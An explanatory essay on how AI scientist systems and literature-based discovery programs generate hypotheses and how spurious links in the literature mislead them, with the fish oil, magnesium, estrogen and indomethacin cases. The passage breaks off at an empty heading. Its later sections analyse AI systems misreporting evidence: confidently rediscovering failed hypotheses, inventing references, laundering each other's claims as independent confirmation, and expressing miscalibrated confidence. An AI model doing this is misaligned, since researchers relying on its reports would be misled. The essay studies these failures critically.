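# Checking whether AI-generated scientific hypotheses rest on spurious links in the literature

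## How machines draw hypotheses from papers and how a link can mislead

Literature-based discovery means deriving new scientific hypotheses by connecting findings published in separate papers. The information scientist Don Swanson began it by hand in 1986, when he compared the titles of two medical literatures and proposed fish oil for Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder. Researchers later automated the search, mostly in biomedicine, where the PubMed database holds abstracts in a form that programs can process. The newest tools are AI scientist systems, which use language models to search papers, propose hypotheses and often analyse data or write up results.

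All of these methods depend on links between concepts. Some of these links are spurious, meaning they appear in the literature but do not reflect the effect they suggest.

### The ABC model

Most older programs use the ABC model. Suppose some papers link A to B, other papers link B to C, and no paper links A to C. The program then outputs the hypothesis that A may affect C. For example, if A is a drug that lowers substance B in the blood, and patients with disease C have too much B, then A is a candidate treatment for C. The two sets of papers often do not cite each other, so a specialist who reads only one set has no chance to notice the connection.

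An open search starts from A alone. The program collects every concept that papers link to A (the Bs), then every concept that papers link to those Bs. It removes any that already have a link to A and ranks the rest as possible Cs. If A has 200 neighbours and each of those has 200 of its own, there are up to 40,000 paths to rank. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, count the large number of intermediate terms among the model's main limitations. Developers use filters to shorten the lists. Some filters keep only certain types of concept, such as genes or drugs, and others delete words too general to be useful, like "treatment". The list of such words for one early program, Arrowsmith, had grown to nearly 9,500 by 2006.

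In a closed search, the user supplies both A and C, and the program looks for Bs that could connect them. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) works through Swanson's own case using only article titles. The C literature contains 4,554 distinct terms and the A literature 1,059. Only 27 terms occur in both, few enough for a person to read through. These shared terms suggest how A might act on C, but nobody has yet measured A and C together, so reviews of the field overstate closed search when they describe it as a way of validating a hypothesis.

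### Link prediction on a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are relations extracted from papers or databases. Each edge is a triple of head, relation and tail, for example (drug A, treats, disease C). *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) describes two ways of building one. The simpler way draws an edge whenever two terms appear in the same article. The more precise way uses language software to extract the relation that the authors stated. Co-occurrence is popular because it scales well, but the edge it draws between a drug and a disease looks the same whether the authors found that the drug cures the disease, causes it or does nothing to it.

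Link prediction then proposes missing edges. Typically, a model learns a list of numbers for each concept, adjusting them until pairs with a known edge score high and random pairs score low. It then scores the pairs that have no edge, and the highest-scoring pairs become hypotheses. The same model can complete a partial triple, such as (?, treats, disease C), by ranking every drug in the graph. *Drug Repurposing for COVID-19 via Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) used this approach to look for existing drugs that might treat the new disease.

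However, a missing edge may mean either that nobody has studied the pair or that several teams studied it, found nothing and never published. In the second case, the model is generating a hypothesis that has already failed.

### The steps of an AI scientist system

AI scientist systems work on the text of papers, and most of them retrieve papers, propose hypotheses, rank them and then test them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google's Co-Scientist, which is built on the Gemini language model. A scientist types in a research goal. One agent (a copy of the model with its own instructions and tools) searches the web for relevant papers and writes hypotheses. Another criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A third runs simulated debates between hypotheses and rates each one using the Elo system from chess.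 A fourth rewrites the top-rated hypotheses, and the cycle repeats. Human experts choose which hypotheses to test in the laboratory. A hypothesis's rating depends on which debates it wins, as judged by a language model, and Gottweis and colleagues caution that the rating does not rest on independent ground truth.

Ghareeb, Chang and Mitchener (2025), in *Robin*, describe a system that also takes part in the testing. Robin proposes an experiment, analyses the data and revises its hypothesis, while humans do the bench work. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which compares several such systems, a language model ranks Robin's candidates by the strength of the supporting literature. Because the literature is both the source of the candidates and the evidence for choosing among them, a single flaw in it can help the same candidate at both steps.

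Testing is faster when the experiment is a piece of code. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, writes and runs programs to check its ideas about machine learning. In biology a test can take months, so it matters a lot which hypotheses are ranked first. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) observes that researchers treat generating plausible hypotheses as largely solved, and that deciding which ones are correct is the harder problem.

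### Four ways a link can be spurious

**Publication bias** is the greater chance that a positive result is published than a null one, a null result being a finding of no effect, no difference or no relationship. Suppose A has no effect on B, and 20 teams test the idea independently at the 5% level, so that each has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. The chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one positive result is therefore

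1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If journals publish only positive results, the literature will usually contain a link from A to B and no record of the teams that found no such link.

Twenty teams is not a fanciful number. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, remarked that often dozens of teams probe the same question, and derived the probability that a relationship is real given that at least one of n teams has reported it:

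R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

Suppose the odds R that a tested relationship is real are 1 to 10, the false-positive rate α is 5%, and the chance β that a study misses a real effect is 20%. If one team tests the relationship, a positive result is right about 62% of the time. If 20 teams test it and we know only that at least one got a positive result, the figure drops to 13%. A bare edge in a co-occurrence graph provides about that much information, because it doesn't record how many teams tested the relationship.

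Antidepressant trials show the effect of selective publication and reporting, because companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they mean to use for approval. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 of these trials. The FDA considered 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others, and in ten of those 25 the authors had omitted or switched outcomes so that the result looked positive. Someone reading only the journals would therefore count 62 of 77 trials as positive, or 81%, whereas the FDA considered 50% of the 105 positive.

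A **citation artifact** is apparent support that comes from how papers cite each other rather than from independent data. Thousands of documents repeat that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced the citations behind both figures through 3,693 documents. Only about 1.5% of the documents that others cite for the numbers provide original data, and 60–80% of the citation paths end in a source that has no data or does not contain the number. The figures could be roughly right, since the available data allow anything from 18 to 50% for crops and 45 to 90% for water. But the repetitions add almost no evidence for them, and a program that weights a link by the number of papers stating it would rate both claims very highly. In a well-known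 case from medicine, *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) maps 675 citations among 242 papers about the supposed role of the protein beta amyloid in a muscle disease.

**Confounding** occurs when two things correlate because a third affects both. Cancer trials often use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that low-risk patients tend to do well on both the surrogate and survival and high-risk patients badly on both, so the two correlate even if a treatment's effect on one is independent of its effect on the other. In the ABC model, A could be a drug, B the surrogate and C survival. The drug may not extend anyone's life even if papers correctly report that it improves the surrogate and that the surrogate correlates with survival.

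**Attention bias** is the excess of recorded links for much-studied genes, drugs and diseases. Suppose 2,000 of a million papers mention a disease. A famous gene that appears in 10,000 of the papers would share about 20 with the disease by chance alone, while an obscure gene that appears in 50 would share 0.1, or effectively none. A program that links terms appearing in the same paper would then link the disease to the famous gene but not the obscure one, even if the obscure one is the real cause. Fixed vocabularies narrow the search further. Kastrin and colleagues note that programs that depend on them concentrate on areas the vocabularies already represent well.

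These problems can compound. A popular gene attracts more teams, and more teams mean more lucky positive results for journals to print.

### Why chains are weak

Suppose now that both links are sound. The step from A to C can still fail, because correlation does not pass reliably along a chain. Write p for the correlation of A and B, q for that of B and C, and r for that of A and C. Then

pq − √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)) ≤ r ≤ pq + √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)).

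If p and q are both 0.5, the product pq is 0.25 and the square root is 0.75, so r can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Two moderate positive correlations are therefore compatible with a perfect positive correlation between A and C, no correlation, or a fairly strong negative one.

*when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a short proof. All three variables are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A is then the sum of a part that follows B, with weight p, and a remainder uncorrelated with B, with weight √(1 − p²). C is split in the same way using q. The parts that follow B contribute pq to the correlation of A and C. The remainders contribute √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)) times their own correlation, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The papers on B contain no information about that correlation.

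When p and q are equal, r is certain to be positive only if both exceed 1/√2, about 0.71. Few correlations in biology or social science are that strong. With nothing else known, the best guess for r is the product pq, so the ABC inference is partly right that positive links make a positive A–C relationship more likely. But the expected relationship is much weaker than the links themselves when they are modest. For example, two correlations of 0.3 give an expected r of 0.09.

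In real data too, A can correlate positively with B, and B with C, while A and C correlate negatively. *Correlation and causation explained*, in the statistics magazine Significance, reproduces an example from Langford, Schwertman and Owens, who looked at New York Yankees batters in the 2000 baseball season. Triples correlated with base hits at 0.526 and base hits with home runs at 0.293, but triples correlated with home runs at −0.096. The sample is small, and removing one unusual player changes the last figure to +0.067, so this is weak evidence about baseball, but it illustrates how little the first two correlations constrain the third. A literature search is usually in a worse position because the A–B and B–C studies measured different people, so even the formula's limits on the A–C correlation need not hold.

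Doubt about the links themselves also compounds. If each of two links is true with probability 0.6, independently of the other, both are true with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A third such link lowers that to 0.22. If the two links are not independent, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Adding separate routes from A to C helps. With three independent two-link chains at 0.36 each, the chance that at least one is sound throughout rises to 74%. This is a fair reason to prefer hypotheses with many linking terms, but only if the chains rest on different data, and a citation artifact can make one dataset look like three.

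### Four verdicts

A spurious link is a defect in the evidence for a hypothesis, but the hypothesis can still be true. The hypothesis that A affects C therefore has to be judged separately, and people often confuse four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | What it takes to establish |
|---|---|---|
| False | A has no meaningful effect on C | Tests large enough to have detected one |
| True but not causal | A and C go together, but changing A does not change C | An association in data, and an experiment on A that leaves C unmoved |
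| True but already known | The effect is real and somebody has reported it | A search of earlier work, including under other names |
| Untested | Nobody has examined A and C together | A search that also covers unpublished studies |

A single failed experiment does not justify labeling a hypothesis "false", since a study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five. Labeling a hypothesis "untested" is also hard to justify, because a search cannot find unpublished null results. An absent edge is ambiguous for the same reason. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist lacks systematic access to negative results.

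Their own work on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, shows how hypotheses from one list can belong in different parts of the table. Expert oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's thirty top-ranked drug candidates for laboratory testing. Three inhibited the cancer cells, but these already had some earlier evidence behind them, so they belong partly under "already known". The other two did little in the one cell line for which the paper shows their results, which isn't enough to call them "false". The experiment left the remaining 25 untested. By the standard that *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sets out, the three successes support only the narrow claim that the system generated candidates that worked in cells under specified conditions, with experts guiding the choice. Whether any of them helps a patient is a separate hypothesis that needs its own test.

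## The view that experiments will sort good hypotheses from bad

Many people who build hypothesis generators accept that the literature contains spurious links, but they don't think this matters much, because a hypothesis is only a suggestion about what to test. If it rests on a bad link, the experiment will probably fail, and the researcher will have wasted one test. On this view, a generator can be wrong most of the time and still be worth using, as long as it is right more often than chance.

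Swanson held this view, as did Neil Smalheiser, who developed the Arrowsmith program with him. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) wrote that they brought two literatures together to "call attention to an apparently unnoticed association that may be worth investigating", not to "prove" that A affects C. Arrowsmith listed the title words that two literatures shared, but they relied on a person who knew the subject to read the papers and decide whether a shared word meant anything.

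A program that generates useful hypotheses may even have to generate many that fail. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, in an essay for the OECD, point out that the safest hypotheses are the obvious ones. If the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may well help too, but specialists don't need a program to suggest that. The further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. If nearly all of a program's hypotheses turned out to be true, they would probably be ones specialists already expected.

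Builders of AI scientist systems add that the faster hypotheses are tested and revised, the less time anyone spends believing a false one. Zenil, Tegner and colleagues (2026) argue for systems that can "close the loop at machine speed", going quickly from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis while humans still set the priorities.

### How much a better generator helps

Suppose researchers run 1,000 hypotheses through a test with 80% power (it detects 80% of real effects) and a 5% false-positive rate. The table compares a poor source of hypotheses, of which 1 in 1,000 is true, with a generator that raises the share to 1 in 20. Both shares are illustrative.

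| Per 1,000 hypotheses tested | 1 in 1,000 true | 1 in 20 true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 1 | 50 |
| Positive results from true hypotheses | 0.8 | 40 |
| Positive results from false hypotheses | 50 | 47.5 |
| Share of positive results that are real | 1.6% | 46% |
| Tests needed per real effect found | 1,250 | 25 |
| Share real after a second, independent positive test | 20% | 93% |

In the right-hand column, 95% of the generator's hypotheses are wrong, yet nearly half of its positive results are real. The number of false positives hardly changes between the columns, so almost all of the improvement comes from having more true hypotheses to find. Repeating the test on the 88 or so positives raises the share that are real to 93%, and takes less than a tenth as many tests as the first round.

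The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (power ÷ false-positive rate)

With these numbers, each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. Odds of 1 to 19 become 16 to 19, a probability of 46%. Odds of 1 to 999 become 16 to 999, or 1.6%, and such a hypothesis needs three positive results in a row to reach 80%.

This is a good argument, but it needs a generator that does more than beat chance. If a generator doubles the rate of true hypotheses from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, still only 3% of positive results will be real. *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), from the biotechnology company Owkin, reports that agents given feedback from experiments found 166–185% more of the genes they were looking for than random selection did, or about 2.7 to 2.9 times as many. With an improvement of that size, 4% of positive results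 would be real if 1 in 1,000 hypotheses in the original pool were true, and just over 70% if 1 in 20 were. So the value of a generator depends heavily on how common true hypotheses were in the pool it searched, which nobody knows for most questions.

The test's errors also have to be unrelated to the generator's errors. The 5% figure covers only errors due to chance. If the generator picks hypotheses because of a confounded correlation, and the test is another observational study with the same confounder, many false hypotheses will pass. If 30% of the false hypotheses pass, only 12% of the positive results from the 1-in-20 generator are real, and repeating the study doesn't help much because the confounder is still there.

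### Fish oil for Raynaud's disease

Swanson's first hypothesis is the field's standard success story. In Raynaud's disease, cold sets off spasms in the blood vessels of the fingers. According to Thilakaratne and colleagues' summary, Swanson noticed that these patients tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump together easily. Other papers found that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil, reduces both the viscosity and the clumping. He concluded in 1986 that fish oil might help.

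DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah soon ran a trial, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing which. They used water baths as cold as 10°C and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes before treatment to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, benefited, but those whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not improve. Among the primary patients who had an attack at the first visit, five of 11 on fish oil could not be made to have one at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

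When the first results appeared as a conference abstract, Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited them as support for his method. His letter makes the modest claim that unconnected literatures are "potential sources of new knowledge", and the trial supports that. The trial is much weaker evidence that fish oil works. The rise from 31 to 46 minutes compares the fish-oil group with itself, not with the olive-oil group. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah give a p-value of 0.05 for five of eleven against one of nine, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about 0.16. The hypothesis was also about Raynaud patients in general, but the benefit appeared in only one type.

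By the arithmetic above, a hypothesis that began with a 1 in 20 chance of being true is still slightly more likely to be false than true after one positive test, even with 80% power. Later research does not seem to have settled whether fish oil helps Raynaud's. PeaceHealth's *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, a guide for patients, gives fish oil two stars out of three, its grade for evidence that is contradictory, insufficient or preliminary. It cites the same result of five patients in eleven.

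It is also unclear how much the literature search contributed to the trial. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah said they were interested in these fatty acids because of their effect on blood vessels starved of blood, which clinicians could have known about without reading Swanson. This uncertainty matters for the claim that nobody would otherwise have had the idea, but not for judging whether the method produces true hypotheses.

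### Magnesium for migraine

In 1988 Swanson proposed that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine, based on eleven indirect connections. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a slow wave of disturbed activity across the surface of the brain, and other researchers suspected that spreading depression plays a part in migraine. Epilepsy provided another connection, since researchers had associated it with migraine and used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of it.

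By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 groups had reported either that migraine patients were short of magnesium or that supplements helped them. That is a better record than fish oil's, but the count mixes two kinds of evidence. Low magnesium in patients is an association, so it can't show that taking magnesium prevents attacks. The count also leaves out any group that looked for either result and found neither.

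Popular accounts are more confident. *The promise of connected science*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery* as saying that therapeutic trials "confirmed" the connection between magnesium and migraine. According to the same passage, a few papers had already suggested the link, mostly in passing, and most scientists ignored them. If so, the hypothesis was partly "already known", and Swanson's contribution was to assemble enough evidence for people to take it seriously, which is useful but different from finding a connection nobody had imagined.

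### What Smalheiser and Swanson claimed about Alzheimer's disease

*Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* (Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas, 2015) lists seven early discoveries that developers use to test new systems. A system passes if it recovers the same pairs. The list includes discoveries about fish oil and about magnesium, as well as "Alzheimer's disease and estrogen" and "Alzheimer's disease and indomethacin", an anti-inflammatory drug. Trials have since had poor results for estrogen and been inconclusive for indomethacin, so the list seems to be weak evidence that the method works.

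However, Smalheiser and Swanson did not propose either drug as a treatment. For estrogen, they took the link between A and C from epidemiological studies that had already suggested it protects against Alzheimer's disease. *Linking Estrogen to Alzheimer's Disease* (Smalheiser and Swanson, 1996) used Arrowsmith to look for B, a reason why estrogen might protect, and suggested its antioxidant activity as a promising one.

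Swanson and Smalheiser reported an indirect connection which implied that indomethacin could worsen Alzheimer's patients' cognitive problems, the opposite of what the list suggests. Clinical and epidemiological evidence had already suggested that the drug might protect against the disease, and they warned neuroscientists about the possible harm. A benchmark entry that contains only the names of the drug and the disease doesn't show whether the drug was predicted to help or harm.

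So it would be unfair to count estrogen as one of their failed predictions. The case is still awkward for literature-based discovery, because it shows how easily a search can find reasons for an effect that may not exist. Preiss and colleagues searched for linking terms in relations that software had extracted from abstracts. After removing the 25 abstracts that mentioned both estrogen and Alzheimer's disease, they found 331 terms linking the two. They found four between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. Estrogen and Alzheimer's are both heavily studied, so we should expect many terms to link them, but the estrogen hypothesis had the most linking terms on this list and did worst in a trial.

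### Estrogen in trials

The observational evidence for estrogen had looked strong. *Estrogen Use May Reduce Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Newswise, 1997) describes a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins and the US National Institute on Aging, who found a 54% lower relative risk among women on estrogen. *Dementia Risk Increases, at Least in Those Who Start Hormone Therapy Late* (Alzforum, 2003) cites a pooled analysis of 14 epidemiological studies which suggested that estrogen could halve the risk. *Is Hormone Replacement Therapy a Risk Factor or a Therapeutic Option* (Mills, Faull and Kwakowsky, 2023) puts the pooled reduction from the studies of that era lower, at almost 30%.

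The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study tested the idea by randomly assigning 4,532 women aged 65 or older who did not have dementia to take either estrogen plus a progestin (a synthetic hormone added to protect the uterus) or a placebo. *Estrogen plus progestin and the incidence of dementia and mild cognitive impairment* (2003) reports that after about four years, 40 women in the hormone group had probable dementia, compared with 21 in the placebo group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which the two groups developed dementia, was 2.05 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.48). It would have been about 0.5 if hormones had halved the risk. The absolute increase was small, at 23 extra cases per 10,000 women a year.

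Confounding is the obvious explanation for the earlier studies' results. Only 12–15% of eligible American women were on estrogen in 1997, and women who sought it out may have been healthier, richer or better educated than those who didn't. Random assignment removes such differences. Defenders of the estrogen hypothesis have other explanations, some of them reasonable.

One explanation was that the progestin caused the harm. The neurologist Sam Gandy, commenting on Alzforum in 2003, noted that nearly all of the laboratory and early clinical evidence came from estrogen alone, and that progestins counteract many of its effects. He pointed to a second arm of the study, then still running, in which women who had had hysterectomies took only estrogen. A year later, Shumaker, Legault and colleagues reported the result in *Conjugated equine estrogens and incidence of probable dementia and mild cognitive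 impairment*. Among 2,947 women, there were 28 cases of probable dementia on estrogen and 19 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.49 with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 2.66. Because the interval includes 1, this isn't good evidence that estrogen alone causes dementia, but it does rule out a halved risk, or even a 30% reduction, in women of that age. Combining the two arms gave a hazard ratio of 1.76.

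A better reply is that the women in the trial may have started estrogen too late. Menopause begins at about 51 on average, so they had typically gone 14 years or more with low estrogen before they took a pill. According to the "critical window" hypothesis, estrogen protects the brain only if a woman starts taking it soon after menopause. Mills and colleagues collect the evidence for this. In the Cache County Study, estrogen appeared protective only in women who started within five years of menopause. In another study, MIRAGE, the benefit was largest in the youngest group, aged 50 to 63. In animals that have gone a long time without estrogen, it no longer restores connections between brain cells.

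Mills and colleagues call the evidence for a window strong, which seems too generous. Researchers proposed the window to explain a trial that had gone against them, and much of the human evidence for it comes from observational studies in which women again chose for themselves whether to take hormones. The same kind of study produced the halved risk. One small trial in women with a mean age of 51 did find better scores on several cognitive tasks after 21 days, but that doesn't show whether hormones prevent dementia at 75. A proper test would assign women to hormones or placebo in their early fifties and follow them for decades.

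Nobody is likely to run that trial soon. Alzforum's editors wrote that the 2003 result effectively ended clinical research on hormone therapy in the United States and made it harder to fund even animal and cell studies of related compounds. The 2003 result was clear for women over 65 taking one particular preparation, made from the urine of pregnant mares, but the field treated it as covering much more. If estrogen does help younger women, the field has rejected a true hypothesis along with a false one.

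### Indomethacin in trials

The protective hypothesis began with a small success. In *Clinical trial of indomethacin in Alzheimer's disease* (1993), Rogers, Kirby and colleagues gave patients indomethacin or a placebo for six months. Average scores over a set of cognitive tests improved by 1.3% on the drug and fell by 8.4% on placebo (p < 0.003). However, a review by Cochrane, which pools evidence on medical treatments, found no statistically significant difference on any individual test. In addition, 10 of the 24 patients on indomethacin had dropped out, compared with 6 of the 20 on placebo.

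de Jong, Jansen and colleagues (2008), in *No Effect of One-Year Treatment with Indomethacin on Alzheimer's Disease Progression*, tried again with a longer trial. They wanted 160 patients but recruited 51 in about four years, partly because the hospital's review board had excluded anyone taking aspirin or certain common heart and blood-pressure drugs. At that rate they would have needed eight more years, so they stopped. After 12 months, patients on indomethacin had worsened by 7.8 points on a 70-point scale and patients on placebo by 9.3. The difference of 1.5 points favoured the drug, with a confidence interval from 4.5 points of harm to 7.5 points of benefit.

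The paper's title says "no effect", but its abstract correctly calls the results inconclusive. De Jong and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point benefit, but with 19 patients finishing in each group, the chance was closer to 20%. The interval includes both the benefit they hoped for and the harm that Swanson and Smalheiser warned about, so the trial gives little evidence for or against either hypothesis. A program that processes only titles, as Arrowsmith did, could not detect that the results were inconclusive.

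Supporters of anti-inflammatory drugs also reply that treatment trials are the wrong test. Alzheimer's may damage the brain for years before symptoms appear, so a drug that could prevent the damage might do nothing for a patient who already has it. The physician Ferris discusses an observational study that fits this idea. It had unusually good pharmacy records, and people who had taken anti-inflammatory drugs for a total of 24 months had a lower risk of Alzheimer's but not of other dementias.

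A prevention trial of two related drugs, naproxen and celecoxib, found no such benefit. Patient Care Online quotes Constantine Lyketsos, one of the trial's investigators, as saying that the drugs did not reduce new cases "at least within the first few years after treatment begins". But the researchers had stopped treatment early, in December 2004, because another trial had linked celecoxib to heart problems. The result counts against the prevention hypothesis but doesn't refute it, and it is even weaker evidence about indomethacin, which nobody in the trial took.

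### When experiments can do the sorting

The founders' argument works best when hypotheses are easy to test. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search with biology. In mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate solution with negligible computation as soon as a system generates it. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative", and a system has to learn from sparse, late results that contain errors.

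Formal proof differs from laboratory testing in its error rate as well as its speed. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of discovery by AI, treats formal proof as a case in which the false-positive rate is zero, because a program such as Lean rejects any proof that does not establish the stated theorem. Under the formula above, a rate of zero means that every positive result is real, however bad the generator. One correct proof in a million attempts is then enough, if there is enough compute to check them all. Laboratory tests do produce false positives, and at the usual rate of 5%, testing a million false hypotheses would yield about 50,000 of them.

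Even in mathematics, quick checks cover only part of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, describes programs that propose inequalities and search a table of known objects for counterexamples. The search is easy, but people still have to decide whether a surviving inequality is new or interesting. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that the computing needed to generate candidates can be expensive, and predicts that the fields that best remove bottlenecks in validation will speed up most. For clinical trials, it suggests software that finds eligible patients in medical records. Such software might have helped de Jong and colleagues a little, but it could not have recruited the patients their rules excluded.

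Cheap tests also need to be informative. For the generator that is right 1 time in 20, reducing a test's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) from 80% to 20% lowers the share of positive results that are real from 46% to 17%. A negative result lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 5% to about 1% with 80% power, but only to 4% with 20% power, so the researcher learns almost nothing from it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that physical tests need interpretation. In the dispute over age and estrogen, for example, the two sides accept the same trial data but disagree about which women it applies to.

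Finally, most of the hypotheses these programs generate have never been tested. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by the main research groups in the field, and report that "some" have been tested and confirmed. Programs generate far more than that. With one method of extracting relations, Preiss and colleagues' system produced about 224 million candidate pairs from papers published between 1960 and 1985, even after filtering removed seven-eighths of them. Even the estrogen trial was possible only because it could draw participants from a much larger study of hormone therapy already under way. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments has to rely on the program's ranking to discard nearly all of its candidates untested.

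## The view that machines inherit and multiply the literature's errors

Programs usually rank their hypotheses using published papers, which critics of AI scientist systems consider a serious problem. Published papers overstate how often hypotheses succeed, so a system that relies on them will too. The critics also expect the system to add biases of its own and to work too fast for researchers to correct the results.

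*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) makes this case in the most detail. Others, including Ioannidis, worry more about people who use AI to mass-produce papers, since those papers become part of the literature that every later system reads. Interviewed by Craig in *John Ioannidis*, he cites an estimate that 5.8% of the biomedical papers published in 2023 were entirely fake, and says the proportion is rising.

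### The null result gap

Chauhan measures the literature's overconfidence with the "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% for the first share and 36% for the second, which is the success rate of a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. The gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56, so a system that took every paper at face value would be wrong about at least 56 of every 100 published hypotheses. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 in drug discovery and 0.35 in cancer biology.

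The definition is sensible, but the two shares come from different sets of papers. The 92% is an assumed figure for psychology as a whole, while the 36% covers 100 particular studies. Researchers may choose to repeat studies that are more surprising or easier to repeat than average, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. Chauhan acknowledges choosing these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented, and expects much smaller gaps in areas such as mathematics.

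A replication can also miss a real effect, but this matters less. If each replication had an 80% chance of confirming a real effect and a 5% chance of confirming a false one, a success rate of 36% would mean that about 41% of the effects were real, and the gap would still be 0.51.

### The amplification index

Chauhan then argues that an AI scientist system widens the gap in three stages. When it retrieves papers, a query about a hypothesis tends to match abstracts that support it, partly because authors often leave null results out of their titles and abstracts. When it writes, the language model turns mixed evidence into a cleaner story. When it evaluates the result, an automated reviewer favours fluent, confident and novel claims, and so decides which hypotheses survive into the next round. Chauhan gives each stage a multiplier and calls the product the amplification index:

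1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Nobody measured these multipliers in a working system. Chauhan calls them "first-order estimates" and bases them loosely on related research. The retrieval multiplier of 1.4 rests partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. But that difference helps bias the literature, so the null result gap already includes it.

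Chauhan shows that smaller multipliers still give an index above 1, such as 1.2 × 1.15 × 1.1 = 1.52. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, which means no stage can reduce the bias, so the conclusion that the pipeline amplifies it is largely an assumption. If the reviewing agent searched for failed replications and halved the bias, the index would be 1.4 × 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.91, and the system would be slightly less biased than the papers it read.

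The paper also uses the same symbol for both the 2.18 and 2.18 times the psychology gap, which is 1.22. Chauhan notes that 1.22 isn't a probability and interprets it as a "saturated" state in which there is little reason left for the system to represent failures. But 1.22 can't be a wider gap either, because the difference between two shares can't exceed 1. In the psychology example, even a system that retrieved only positive results would have a gap of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, just 1.14 times the original.

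The 2.18 can be read more charitably as multiplying the odds of a positive result. If 92% of results are positive, those odds are 92 to 8, or 11.5. Multiplying by 2.18 gives about 25, which means 96% positive and a gap of 0.60. A system that reads 25 papers on a topic would then see one null result instead of two. That could matter, but most of the 0.60 gap was there before the system did anything, so in a literature this one-sided, inheriting the bias is a much bigger problem than multiplying it.

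### Four failure modes

Chauhan describes four ways in which such systems could mislead researchers. In "confident rediscovery", a system proposes a hypothesis that has already failed. The example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Many experiments seemed to support it, but in 2016 a large replication across many laboratories found little sign of the effect. If somebody asks an AI scientist in 2026 for ways to improve self-control, and it retrieves only the earlier papers, it could write a plausible proposal with genuine citations and no invented facts, and an automated reviewer could approve it.

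This is a thought experiment, and ego depletion should be one of the easier cases for a real system, because the failed replication is published and well known. An unpublished null result is much harder to find, but a human expert may not know about it either. Chauhan replies that an expert can easily reject one bad proposal, but thousands would take up a lot of experts' time.

"Ghost evidence accumulation" occurs when several systems draw on the same biased papers, reach the same false conclusion and then cite each other, so that their agreement looks like independent support. In the closely related "replication laundering", one system cites another's claim as evidence, and the claim later reappears as a confirmation. The effect could be large. In the previous section's example, a second, independent positive test raised the probability of a hypothesis from 46% to 93%. If the supposed second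 test is only a machine's restatement of the first, the probability is still 46%, but a reader who counts both will believe it is 93%.

The last is "confidence miscalibration", in which a system expresses high confidence in claims that nobody has replicated. Chauhan considers this and ghost evidence the most urgent, because each output can look fine on its own.

Chauhan does not claim that current systems have already produced all four, and concedes that there is no direct evidence of replication laundering. As an example of ghost evidence, Chauhan cites 100 invented references that the company GPTZero found in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. This isn't a very good example, because anyone can expose an invented reference by looking it up, whereas ghost evidence consists of real papers that appear to agree.

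### How citation turned a hypothesis into a fact

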